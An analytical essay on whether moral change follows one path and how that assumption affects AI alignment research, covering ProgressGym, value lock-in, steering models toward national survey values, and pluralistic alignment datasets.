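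The philosopher Amy Allen's *The End of Progress* (2016) criticizes theorists such as Jürgen Habermas and Axel Honneth for supporting their moral standards partly by presenting European modernity as the outcome of a learning process. Allen argues that people can pursue progress as a goal for the future without claiming it as a fact about the past. The claim about the past risks circularity, because people judge history by standards that the same history gave them. It has also been used to justify colonial rule. Huemer's list of issues is vulnerable to the charge of circularity, because an observer who cared most about piety and respect for elders would draw up a different list and see centuries of decline.

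Hanson doubts that much of the recent change is progress. In *World Value Drift*, he discusses Jackson and Medvedev's finding that national values have moved apart, and calls it mildly good news because the rest of the world has not followed the rich West. He worries that cultural selection is now weak, so societies with harmful values no longer lose out to others as they once did. Values can then drift uncorrected, and a world with little diversity has few alternatives if the drift turns out badly. This is a reason to be cautious about any shared direction, but it doesn't show that a particular change, such as greater acceptance of divorce, is harmful. Cultural selection is also an imperfect guide to moral progress, because a value that helps a society outlast its rivals may be unjust.

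### What the surveyed divergence refutes

Huemer's three main premises are that values have become more liberal over the long run, that societies are converging on liberal values, and that moral truth best explains this. Surveys have recorded divergence since 1981, which bears mainly on the claim of convergence.

Divergence over a few decades is compatible with convergence over centuries. If ten countries all score 0.2 for acceptance of homosexuality and five of them move to 0.8, the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.3. If the other five follow a century later, the standard deviation falls back to 0. Someone who surveyed only the first half of this change would correctly report divergence. Huemer expects agreement to take centuries or even millennia, so the surveys alone can't refute him.

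Huemer has a harder time explaining movement in the opposite direction. Growing support for obedience in Pakistan and falling emancipative values in Russia don't look like early stages of the same change. He could attribute them to bias, but if he attributes every advance to insight and every retreat to bias, no survey result could count against his theory. He needs a way to identify bias that doesn't depend on the direction in which opinion moved.

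The surveys provide little evidence about the long-run trend in the practices on Huemer's list. They don't measure slavery or judicial torture, and a country can reject both while disapproving of divorce. They also don't test whether liberal values are correct. Schooling, trade and the spread of developmental idealism might explain worldwide agreement on abortion just as well as the truth of the shared view would. Hanson expects elites outside the West to stay closer to Western values and others to follow them eventually, so he too could predict convergence, for reasons unrelated to truth.

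Evidence from societies with little contact would be more useful, because copying could not explain their agreement. The closest evidence is Zhong and colleagues' study of Chinese fiction, in which values such as love and friendship rose before Western novels arrived but fell when the economy declined. This pattern fits the effects of prosperity better than the discovery of a moral truth, which a society should not lose in a depression. However, those values differ from Huemer's liberalism, and evidence from a single country can't settle the question.

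### What counts as an error in a model

If a model consistently prefers the values of later societies, whether that is an error depends partly on what makes moral claims true. Realists think the truth of a moral claim depends on facts that are independent of anyone's opinion. Relativists think it depends on the standards of a particular society, and constructivists think it depends on what people would agree to by reasoning together under fair conditions. The table applies these views to three invented cases.

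| The model's behaviour | Realist | Relativist | Constructivist |
|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers a description of a society only because it carries a later date | Error: a date doesn't make values correct | Error: no neutral standard ranks the two periods | Error: a date is not a reason that people would have to accept |
| It tells Pakistani parents that they are wrong to prize obedience | Error only if prizing obedience is not in fact wrong | Error if their society's standards approve of it | Error unless its reasons would persuade them in fair discussion |
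| It ranks a society without slavery above the same society with it | Correct, if slavery is unjust | Correct by present standards, but not by those of the slaveholders' time | Correct: enslaved people would not agree to slavery under fair conditions |

A liberal realist might defend a mild preference for later dates. Huemer holds that current practices are reliably better than past ones, so a later date could be weak evidence that a society's practices are better when a model has no other information. With full descriptions of both societies, the date should make almost no difference, so swapping the dates would be a fair test on any of these views.

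Factual mistakes are also faults under all three views. If a model's output states that support for obedience fell in Pakistan, it is wrong whether or not obedience is a good value. Developers can correct such errors without settling any dispute in moral philosophy.

The one-path assumption is that all societies change in the same direction. As Buchanan and Powell's position shows, someone can reject it and still believe that some values are better than others, and that slavery and torture are wrong everywhere. If anything, someone who thinks progress can be reversed has more reason to defend it.

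### Training models to anticipate progress

Some AI researchers have tried to build moral change into alignment, the work of making AI systems act on human values. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, worried that models trained on today's preferences would reinforce today's moral blind spots. They wanted models to learn from history how values change. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained 18 models on it, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first.

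Qiu and colleagues started from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and trained them further on each century's writing. The Llama models had already learned from modern text, so the resulting models are not limited to their period. A modern model had also cleaned up some of the historical text and put it into modern English. As a result, the models' answers can sound oddly detached. The thirteenth-century model's answer to a question about how God and the king are related was that in many monarchies people often regard the king as God's appointee, which reads more like a modern encyclopedia entry than something a medieval subject would write. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect historical values, and that the texts are overwhelmingly in English.

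They measured each model's values with 5,104 questions grouped into 19 dimensions, then set three tasks. In the first, an AI system has to keep up with values as they change from century to century. In the second, it has to anticipate later values. In the third, the AI system and simulated humans influence each other's values.

The scoring of the benchmark's second task builds in an assumption about direction, because it favors systems whose values best match later centuries. It compares a system's values with those of every century, takes the best match from each century or any later one, and adds up the results. Suppose there were only three centuries, and a system's similarity to them, in order, was 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It would score 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. A system with the same numbers in reverse order would score 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, which is higher only because its best match comes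 last.

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral, with no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. It is neutral in that they don't specify which values later centuries should hold. But they call their forecasting score a measure of progress, and they code one answer to each question as the "progressively-inclined" one. A system that correctly predicted a century of growing cruelty would score high on progress, because the benchmark treats an accurate forecast as if it met a moral standard.

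The results give little support to simple extrapolation. The first method trained the system on each century's current preferences. The second extended the latest change in a straight line, so that a preference that had moved from −1 to +1 would reach +3 a century later. The third also allowed the pace of change to vary. In every comparison, either the first or the third method scored best. On the task with influence in both directions, the third scored 39.0 out of 45 with one training technique, and the first scored 36.7. With another technique, extrapolation left the system unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory, and nine centuries give only eight steps for learning how values change.

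### Value lock-in

Lock-in is the lasting dominance of one set of values or beliefs, with the alternatives marginalized or lost. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied how chatbots might cause it. A model learns opinions from its users and repeats them, and users mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. The next version of the model learns from these more confident users.

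In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. The system gives each person's reported belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the system's a weight of λ₂. The group becomes confident in a false answer when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the result is 4, well above the threshold. With both at 0.05, it is 0.25, and the group finds the truth. This applies directly only to questions with a true answer. On questions of value, realists could read it as a warning about moral error, but antirealists only as a warning about lost diversity.

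The same researchers used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that was summarizing their opinions. On all four topics, which included population decline and campaign finance, the simulated people ended up close together near one end of the range of opinion. Nothing in the design favoured the liberal end.

Evidence from real users is mixed. The researchers analysed a year of conversations with GPT models and measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. After each of three model updates, the trend turned downward. Among the most active users, the estimated effect of updates was also negative but not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The researchers could not rule out other causes, and what people ask a chatbot about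 is only an indirect sign of what they value.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated lock-in through personal assistants at Google DeepMind. Each user's values adapt to a changing environment, while an assistant pulls the user back towards its record of what the user used to value. In most of the simulations the environment takes a random walk, so no direction is favoured. For steady change, they derived how far a single user falls behind:

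lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

Here v is the speed of change, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how fast the assistant updates its record, and w is how fast the user adapts. With the default settings (v = 0.002, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), a user with no assistant influence lags by 0.04 units. A pull of 0.1 doubles the lag to 0.08, and a pull of 0.5 raises it to 0.24. Faster updating reduces the lag. With a pull of 0.1, raising λ to 0.5 cuts it from 0.08 to 0.048.

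The simulation doesn't assume that later values are better, but it counts falling behind the environment as a loss. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical prescription and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, but their measure of success can't represent such resistance. If a false scare about outsiders made a society less inclusive, as Buchanan and Powell fear, an assistant that updated quickly would help its user adapt to the new hostility. One that updated slowly would hold the user back, which the simulation would count as harm.

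The same difficulty arises with individuals. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines which preferences an AI system should follow when a person's moral judgements change, for instance about who should receive a donated kidney. It concludes that the answer depends on whether the change was arbitrary or came from adopting new values. Methods that learn only from people's choices can't distinguish between the two, because the data doesn't include people's reasons for changing their minds.

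## Steering a model's cultural values

Users whose values change can correct an assistant that falls behind. No user can do this for a model that represents Indian opinion in 2012 or 2040, so the analyst who sets it up has to look for its mistakes in advance. The analyst chooses a population, a date, target data and a method, and then checks the result. The one-path assumption can enter at every stage, often unintentionally.

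### The population and the date

"India today" is too vague a target for steering a model. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared models with survey answers from 13 combinations of country and language. Their Indian target included only people interviewed in Hindi, and their Canadian target only people interviewed in French. A model could match both perfectly and still misrepresent Tamil speakers or people in Ontario. The latest survey wave also took place in different years in different countries, such as 2018 in Colombia and 2023 in India.

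An analyst steering a model assumes a single path of modernization when she describes a society by its supposed stage, such as "a developing country", instead of by its name and a year. She also assumes it when she treats young graduates in Mumbai as a preview of what all Indians will later think. She can test the model by replacing the country's name with that of another country at a similar income. If the answers hardly change, the model is describing a level of development. Pluralistic alignment deals with the separate question of whose values a model ought to represent, but the analyst has to state her choice before she can check the model's answers.

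### The target data

The best targets are survey answers to individual questions from a known year, including the share of people who chose each option. The analyst should set aside some questions and at least one survey year for checking, and note the sampling error. India's 2023 survey had 1,692 respondents, so a share near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points, or more if the sample was unevenly drawn.

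Gaps between surveys make the one-path assumption easy to adopt, because a straight line is the easiest way to fill them. Zimbabwe was surveyed in 2001, 2012 and 2020, and its path turned by 146 degrees in 2012. Without the 2012 survey, an analyst would see only a short, steady drift. The two steps between surveys add up to 0.49 units. If they were equally long, a straight line from 2001 to 2020 would miss Zimbabwe's 2012 position by about 0.23 units, more than half the average country's distance from the centre of the map.

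### Prompts that name a country

The simplest method is to name the country in the prompt, and the exact wording matters. Wedgwood and colleagues asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions in four ways. One prompt contained only the question, in the local language. The others added a sentence such as "I am from India", "Answer as if you are from India" or "How do you think someone from India would answer?"

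Each prompt was scored by how much closer it brought the model's answers to the survey's, compared with the model's ordinary answers in English. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4's ordinary answers were 0.343 from the surveyed ones on average. Asking for a prediction cut this distance to 0.270, an improvement of 0.073.

| Improvement over the ordinary answer | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
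|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User comes from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Model answers as someone from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Model predicts the answer of someone from the country | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three country prompts worked about equally well, but it removed only about a fifth of GPT-5.4's error. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because the model had to pick one option, while the survey recorded a spread of opinion. Gemini's score leaves out the 21 percent of questions for which it gave no usable answer.

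The prompts' effects varied by topic, so they did not simply make the models more traditional. Answers about religion moved furthest towards the surveys, while answers about trust in institutions still matched them poorly. GPT-5.4, for example, greatly overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions. The models also handled large contrasts better than small ones. GPT-5.4 improved by 0.093 for India but by only 0.010 for Great Britain.

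These prompts named no year, and the one-path assumption can also affect the answer when a prompt does name one. The model may have learned little about India in 2006 and instead adjust its current picture of the country in the usual direction. Its path would then stay straight where the surveyed path turns. India's surveyed path turned by 169 degrees in 2012, but when Daryani and colleagues named the survey years in their prompts, GPT-5.5's path turned by only 15 degrees and Qwen3.6-Plus's by 43.

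### Detailed personas

A persona is a description of the person the model should answer as. Whether more detail makes the answers more realistic depends largely on who writes it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, used six open models to generate about a million personas of Americans. The simplest contained only census facts such as age, sex, race and state. For fuller versions, a model added income and occupation, then political views and hobbies. For the fullest, it wrote a free-form description.

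When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered as them, personas with more model-written detail cast more votes for the Democrats in a simulated 2024 presidential election. With the most detailed personas, the Democrats won every state. Simulated votes for 2016 and 2020 shifted the same way, although the models' training text probably included the real results. On 20 other questions, more detailed personas leaned towards environmentally friendly cars, liberal arts degrees and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues describe this as a shift from traditional to progressive perspectives. They had no human answers to those 20 questions, so only the election results show that the shift was an error.

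The study covers one country and doesn't show that models expect societies to become more progressive over time. But the same bias could easily be mistaken for modernization in a simulation of change. If an analyst wrote short personas for India in 2001 because there was little material, then had a model write long ones for 2023, the simulated population would become more progressive even if Indian opinion had stayed the same. Personas for different years therefore need the same fields and length.

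Adding just an occupation to the prompt can change a model's answers. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five open models the map's ten questions, naming one of 234 occupations each time but no country. Answers for auditors and cybersecurity analysts were more secular and less self-expressive than those for designers and counsellors, while answers for religious occupations were more traditional. Most of the answers stayed in a Western-leaning part of the map.

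An analyst who assumes India will have fewer farmers and more designers in 2040 will therefore get a change in values from the job titles alone. Revised modernization theory predicts that work affects values. But the model's associations with the word "designer" would determine the size of this change, so the analyst should compare them with Indian designers' and farmers' survey answers.

### Personas from real answers

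Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, built personas from a sample of real survey respondents instead of inventing biographies. They turned each person's answers to the values map's ten questions into ten sentences beginning with "You". A model then answered 35 other survey questions as that person, and they averaged its answers over many such people. They tested 12 models on ten countries, nine of them from the edges of the map.

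These personas predicted average answers better than a country prompt in most cases. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana that the models otherwise described poorly. The personas also did better than ones based on demographic facts such as age and education. Adding the person's nationality helped only slightly, which suggests that the ten answers already contained much of the information that nationality provides.

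A sentence saying that someone opposes homosexuality can lead a model to assume that the person is conservative about everything, which is the one-path assumption applied to an individual. Abels and colleagues therefore asked the model that wrote the sentences to word them in a way that blocked such inferences. Sentences without this wording gave significantly worse predictions.

The simulated populations still agreed with one another too much. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, T, a setting that evens out the probabilities of a model's possible answers. But this also pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Abels and colleagues added a correction that keeps the average fixed:

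qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) × e^(βrₖ)

In this formula, pₖ is the model's original probability for option k, rₖ is the option's number on the scale, and qₖ is the new probability. β takes the value that restores the original average. Suppose a model gives options 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 60, 38 and 2 percent, for an average of 1.42. A temperature of 2 changes these to 51, 40 and 9 percent and raises the average to 1.59. The correction then gives 63, 32 and 5 percent, which returns the average to 1.42 and leaves option 3 more than twice as likely as it was originally.

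In a simulation of cultural change, raising the temperature alone could look like liberalization. If nearly everyone in a country rejects divorce, evening out the answers makes the country appear more tolerant. The correction prevents that, but it also preserves any error in the average. Abels and colleagues predicted some of a population's answers from its other answers, so their results don't show that the method works for a year without a survey.

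### Activation directions and fine-tuning

Dang and colleagues found that activation steering usually moves a model on both axes of the map at once. It also applies the same push to every question.

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, compared this approach with a panel of four personas. They used survey data to build the panel for each of 20 countries, with three personas for different age groups and one for the whole population. They tested models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, so the results concern moral preferences and not the two value axes. They measured the distance between a model's six preferences, such as sparing the young, and those reported by people in each country.

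For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the distance was 0.454 without any treatment, 0.452 with a paragraph describing the country's values, 0.430 with a fixed activation direction, and 0.346 with the panel. The comparison may understate how well activation steering can work, since Dao-Sy and colleagues tried only one layer and one strength and acknowledge that a wider search might do better.

Their method rests on the idea that a model should move less when the personas disagree. If d is the true distance to the target, s² is the variance of the personas' errors and N is their number, the best fraction of the panel's suggested move is:

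d² / (d² + s²/N)

With d = 1, s² = 4 and four personas, the model should go half the way. In practice nobody knows d, so the method used a substitute based on whether two runs of the calculation agreed. Removing the adjustment that this substitute controlled slightly improved the average result on all seven models. Most of the method's gain came from averaging the personas and from pulling each decision towards the model's earlier decisions for the same country.

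The gain was also only partly specific to each country. When Dao-Sy and colleagues gave the method the profile of the most dissimilar country available, the distance rose from 0.356 to 0.359 in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.395 to 0.416 in a 14-billion-parameter one. Less extreme answers score better on this measure, so a method can improve its score by making a model more moderate for every country. An analyst should therefore repeat this swap with her own method. If she is steering a model toward India and Jordan's data work almost as well as India's, she has not shown that the model represents India.

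An analyst can also fine-tune the model on survey answers. Abels and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuned models predicted opinion well on familiar tasks but less well on new questions. Fine-tuning on several survey years could also teach a model the one-path assumption directly, because the model could reduce its average error by learning the drift that most countries share and applying it everywhere. An analyst could detect this mistake by leaving countries whose values reversed direction out of the training data and testing the model on them.

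### India in 2040

Suppose an analyst wants to simulate Indian opinion in 2040. She expects India to close a quarter of its income gap with Denmark by then, so she pushes the model a quarter of the way from India to Denmark on the values map. Suppose India is at (−0.2, −0.1) and Denmark at (0.6, 0.9), in invented coordinates where the first number measures secular-rational values and the second measures self-expression. Her target is then (0.0, 0.15). To reach it, she subtracts the model's average activations for Indian answers from those for Danish answers and adds a quarter of the difference to the model's activations.

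This is reading history sideways. Denmark was once as poor as India may be in 2040, but the line between the two countries doesn't show what Danes believed then. Some of the difference comes from Denmark's Protestant heritage, which economic growth in India won't reproduce. The activations will also reflect every other difference between text about the two countries, such as the weather and the welfare state. A quarter of the difference also doesn't correspond to 17 years, because steering strength has no connection with time.

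Scores on the two axes also change in a fixed ratio along the line. In this example, each 0.08-unit increase in secular-rational values comes with a 0.10-unit increase in self-expression values. Revised modernization theory instead expects the ratio to change as a country moves from industry to services.

India's survey record makes the forecast look worse. India was surveyed in 2001, 2006, 2012 and 2023, and its path nearly reversed direction in 2012 on both axes. Extending the line from 2006 to 2012 would therefore have given a less accurate forecast than assuming no change.

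India's steps before and after the turn, from 2006 to 2012 and from 2012 to 2023, add up to 0.37 units. If they were equally long, continuing the first step at the same pace would take India 0.52 units from its 2023 position by 2040, while continuing the second would take it 0.29 units in almost the opposite direction. These forecasts would be 0.81 units apart, about twice the average country's distance from the centre of the map, even though both extend a straight line through real Indian data. The line to Denmark doesn't show this uncertainty because it leads to Denmark whatever India's past was.

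Four surveys can't show whether India's reversal after 2012 will last, but an analyst can use them to test her method before relying on it. She can hide the 2023 survey, predict its results from the earlier ones, and compare the error with that of a forecast of no change. The language model may have been trained on the 2023 results, so success would be weaker evidence for the method than failure would be against it.

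For 2040 itself, the analyst should write several scenarios. In one, opinion stays as it was in 2023. In others, the latest change continues or reverses. Another could treat generations separately, because everyone aged 18 to 34 in 2040 was a child in 2023 and so was missing from that year's survey of adults. Suppose this group makes up a third of adults in 2040, and 40 percent of older adults still accept divorce. If between 30 and 60 percent of the younger group accept it, the national figure will be between 37 and 47 percent. The analyst should report that range and the assumptions behind it.

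She can then build a simulated population for each scenario by reweighting real survey respondents. If 40 percent of Indians accepted divorce in 2023 and 47 percent do in the scenario, she gives those who accept it a weight of 47/40, or 1.18, and everyone else a weight of 53/60, or 0.88. Each respondent keeps their other answers, so a devout woman who accepts divorce remains devout. Reweighting can't produce combinations of opinions that nobody in the survey held, which is a serious limit for a forecast 17 years ahead.

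### Five checks

| Check | What to do | Sign of the one-path assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A society that reversed | Ask about each survey year in India, Japan or Indonesia | The path continues forward where the surveys turn back |
| A society that hardly changed | Do the same for Colombia or the Philippines | Later years are more secular and self-expressive |
| The untargeted axis | Steer on one axis and measure both | The other axis moves more than surveys would predict |
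| Variation within the country | Compare the spread of answers, and the gaps between groups, with the survey | Everyone moves together and dissenting groups disappear |
| Dates without surveys | Hide a survey year and predict it, then compare several methods for the dates that have no survey | Every method gives a smooth path towards the modern corner, with little uncertainty |

The checks on societies that reversed and societies that hardly changed are best used together, because a model that gives the same answers for every year will pass the check for Colombia, which hardly changed, but fail the one for India, which reversed. Colombia and the Philippines are the safest choices for a stable society because their classification didn't depend on the cutoff. The United States and Uruguay are poor test cases because Gemini 3.6 Flash's default answers were within 0.08 units of its answers for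 either country, so a method that had no effect would still give answers close to those.

Reversals can also test whether a steering method moves the axis it wasn't meant to move. Indonesia turned back only on the traditional versus secular-rational axis, and Japan only on the survival versus self-expression axis. A method that always moves both axes together can't reproduce either reversal. Each axis needs its own score, because an overall distance can hide a failure on one of them. At the six surveyed reversals, Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced 92 percent of the movement on the traditional versus secular-rational axis but only 32 percent on the other.

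Variation within a country is harder to restore than its average answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, found that a model's activations for different personas became more alike in its later layers. They added vectors for traits such as religion and education to the activations, along with random noise so that simulated people with the same traits would still differ. In tests on World Values Survey questions, this made the answers more varied and brought them closer to the survey's. But noise can reproduce the overall amount of disagreement without reproducing the differences between groups, so the analyst also needs to check whether, say, older and younger Indians differ as they do in the survey.

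### Whether a coarse target is better than the default

A developer could accept these problems and still defend steering a model towards two coordinates. An unsteered model already leans towards self-expression values, and often towards secular ones, although nobody chose that position for Ghana or India. People can inspect and dispute a stated target, even a crude one.

Abels and colleagues' results partly support this defence, because answers to the map's ten questions improved predictions on 35 others, most of all where models had been least accurate. But their personas contained individual people's answers, which carry far more information than a country's two coordinates. The questions also didn't help everywhere, as the one on postmaterialism improved predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico. A model given only two coordinates has to infer everything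 else, including trust in institutions, which it predicts poorly.

The default is also too easy to beat to be a useful standard. Asking a model to predict how Indians would answer takes almost no effort, so a two-axis target should do better than that prompt on questions outside the ten. The developer can run this comparison for any date with a survey, and if the coarse target wins, she has good reason to use it. She has no surveyed target for 2040, so using coordinates for that year would only replace the unexamined default with a forecast that is also unexamined. India's 2023 answers, labelled with their date, would be a safer starting point.

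## Pluralistic alignment when societies change in different directions

Pluralistic alignment means building AI systems that serve people with differing values without averaging the differences away. The developer of a public assistant can't choose one population and one date, as an analyst steering a model does, because Indians, Danes and Nigerians all use the assistant, and people within each country disagree. The one-path assumption makes pluralistic alignment harder, because a model that has learned it will treat many of those differences as temporary.

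### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a system could be pluralistic. It could present all the reasonable answers to a question, adopt whatever perspective someone chooses, or reproduce the spread of opinion in a population.

The first form is Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if some evidence supports it or a significant share of people would agree with it, though developers may exclude some answers for reasons such as safety. Suppose a woman in Lahore asks whether her parents should choose her husband. A pluralistic answer would cover the case for letting them choose, the case for choosing for herself, and compromises such as a veto. A model with the one-path assumption could list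 all of these and still describe the first as a disappearing custom, and a developer with the same assumption might exclude it. Both outcomes would rest on a guess about which way the window is moving, and in Pakistan the guess can be wrong, since support for teaching children obedience has grown there.

Steerable pluralism lets a user or operator choose the perspective a model answers from, which could be a culture, a philosophy or a single value. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats both cultural alignment and personalization as forms of steerable pluralism. If a model has learned the two axes of the values map as one line, steering can only move its answers along that line. A devout student who wants help organizing a petition might ask for more emphasis on having a say and get answers that are also less religious.

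A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as the target population does. If 49 percent of Pakistanis name obedience as an important quality for children, the model should name it in 49 percent of its answers. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that a distribution that represents a population well at one time may not do so later. The target therefore needs a date. A developer who keeps the 49 percent for ten years assumes that Pakistanis' views have not changed, while one who lowers it each year assumes that Pakistan is following Australia. Users would see a precise figure either way and have no reason to doubt it.

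Ordinary post-training can also work against this third form. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models' answers with Japanese survey answers, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Post-training raised the distance from 0.33 to 0.51 for Gemma 7B and from 0.40 to 0.55 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Those models are now old, and the distance doesn't indicate which values the models moved toward.

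### What people choose when the answers differ

Developers usually learn people's preferences by showing them a few candidate answers and recording which one they pick. If every candidate expresses the same values, developers can't learn from these choices which values people prefer. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied this problem at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* and released the Community Alignment dataset.

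The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Who were the Normans?", and chose among four answers to each. One was Llama 3.3 70B's default answer. For most requests, the other three varied along one of the two axes of the values map, one at each pole and a balanced one between them. A secular-rational or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival-minded one 0. Someone who made two secular choices, one balanced and one traditional would average 2.5 / 4, or 0.625.

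In all five countries, people's scores clustered around the middle but spread into all four quarters of the map. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had an AI judge score the answers. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expressive quarter. Four answers drawn from a model included at least one traditional answer only 15 percent of the time on average, and at least one survival-minded answer 30 percent of the time. Only 41 percent of people scored as high on both axes as the lowest-scoring models. In Hindi, some models' answers were more traditional and survival-minded than in English.

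The 41 percent figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because the main analysis left out every case where a participant chose the default answer. Americans chose it 61 percent of the time, Italians 53, French participants 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choice among four answers. Participants may have liked how the default answer was written more than the values it expressed. Counting these choices moved people's scores towards self-expression, but many in every country remained on the survival side.

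The distributions also looked similar across countries. The two axes, which separate countries well when people answer questions about God or abortion, did not separate them on requests for travel tips or speeches. So for everyday use, a user's nationality is a poor predictor of which of these answers she would prefer.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues also tested whether models could learn preferences for each pole. An AI judge picked the candidate closest to the pole, and the researchers trained models on its choices. For Llama 3.1 8B and one common training method, the table shows how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. A result of 50 percent means the model learned nothing.

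| Preference to learn | Candidates drawn separately from one model | Candidates drawn separately from 21 models | One model asked for varied candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Adding 20 more models helped little, because they all gave similar answers. Asking a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" worked much better. The models could evidently write traditional answers but rarely did so unprompted.

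The researchers used that general instruction to generate candidates for the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The two axes shaped the survey and the training experiment, but the instruction doesn't mention them.

### Whether the two axes correct the assumption

Using the axes this way corrects part of the problem, because the design doesn't treat either pole as a later stage of the other. People who prefer a traditional answer can find one among the candidates. Each request tests only one axis, so a person can score as both traditional and self-expressive.

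However, the judge's instructions partly merge the axes. In the training experiment, they list individual autonomy as both a secular-rational value and a self-expression value, so an answer that favours autonomy can score higher on both axes. In the earlier comparison of 21 models, the instructions for the survival versus self-expression axis mistakenly describe the less self-expressive answer as "more traditional". The main result of the training experiment still holds, since the same judge set the target and marked the outcome. But anyone who reused the judge to test whether a model can move on one axis alone would get scores that are already partly linked by the instructions.

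Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that measuring instruments help create what they observe. If developers keep checking for diversity on two axes, they will fix the gaps they find there and may overlook others, such as disagreements about what people owe their ancestors. Zhang, Milli and colleagues say that the axes don't capture all human preferences, and use them as a minimum that any preference dataset should meet. That use is reasonable, but a developer who treated the axes as a full list of what people disagree about could correct the tilt towards one corner of the map and still miss disagreements that the map leaves out. The dataset also can't show how values change, because its annotators did all their work in 2025.

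### Better matches with less variety

Developers who have data on people's values usually fine-tune a model on it. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, did this with six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. They trained each model on the answers that 20 people in each of 14 countries gave to 31 World Values Survey questions. They then tested each model on personas that described other respondents by details such as sex, age, region and education.

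Their alignment score measures how close a model's answer is to that of the real person behind the persona. On a scale with k options, two answers a and b score 1 − |a − b| / (k − 1), so identical answers score 1 and answers at opposite ends score 0. The diversity score uses the same formula to measure how much the model's answers differ between personas from different countries. Both scores are averaged and reported on a scale from 0 to 100.

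Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, and sharply reduced diversity.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Human respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity between countries | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
| Answers matching the most common human choice | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% | 50% |
| Different options used per question | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |

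A model can score higher by giving less varied answers. Suppose 60 percent of a country choose 4 on a four-point scale and 40 percent choose 1. A model that answers 4 for everyone scores 0.60, though it never gives the minority's answer. A model that reproduces the split but assigns the answers to people at random scores only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The diversity score compares people in different countries, so it doesn't measure whether a model preserves disagreement within a country. The number of options the model uses gives some evidence of this, since a model that uses little more than one option per question can't represent much disagreement anywhere.

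This flattening differs from the one-path assumption. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" for every persona, although 54 percent of real respondents chose "trust somewhat". Distrust of outsiders belongs at the survival end of the map, so the models did not converge on modern values here. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data didn't prevent the flattening. But the practical effect is similar, because a model that gives nearly the same answers for Nigeria and New Zealand can't show the two countries moving apart.

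The people whom a model already represents poorly may lose the most. Zhang, Xu and Zhang looked at the Nigerian groups that the models matched worst. Training on all 14 countries worsened the match in three of the six models, with the largest fall from 51.5 to 37.6. The match worsened in all six when the training data excluded the United States and Australia.

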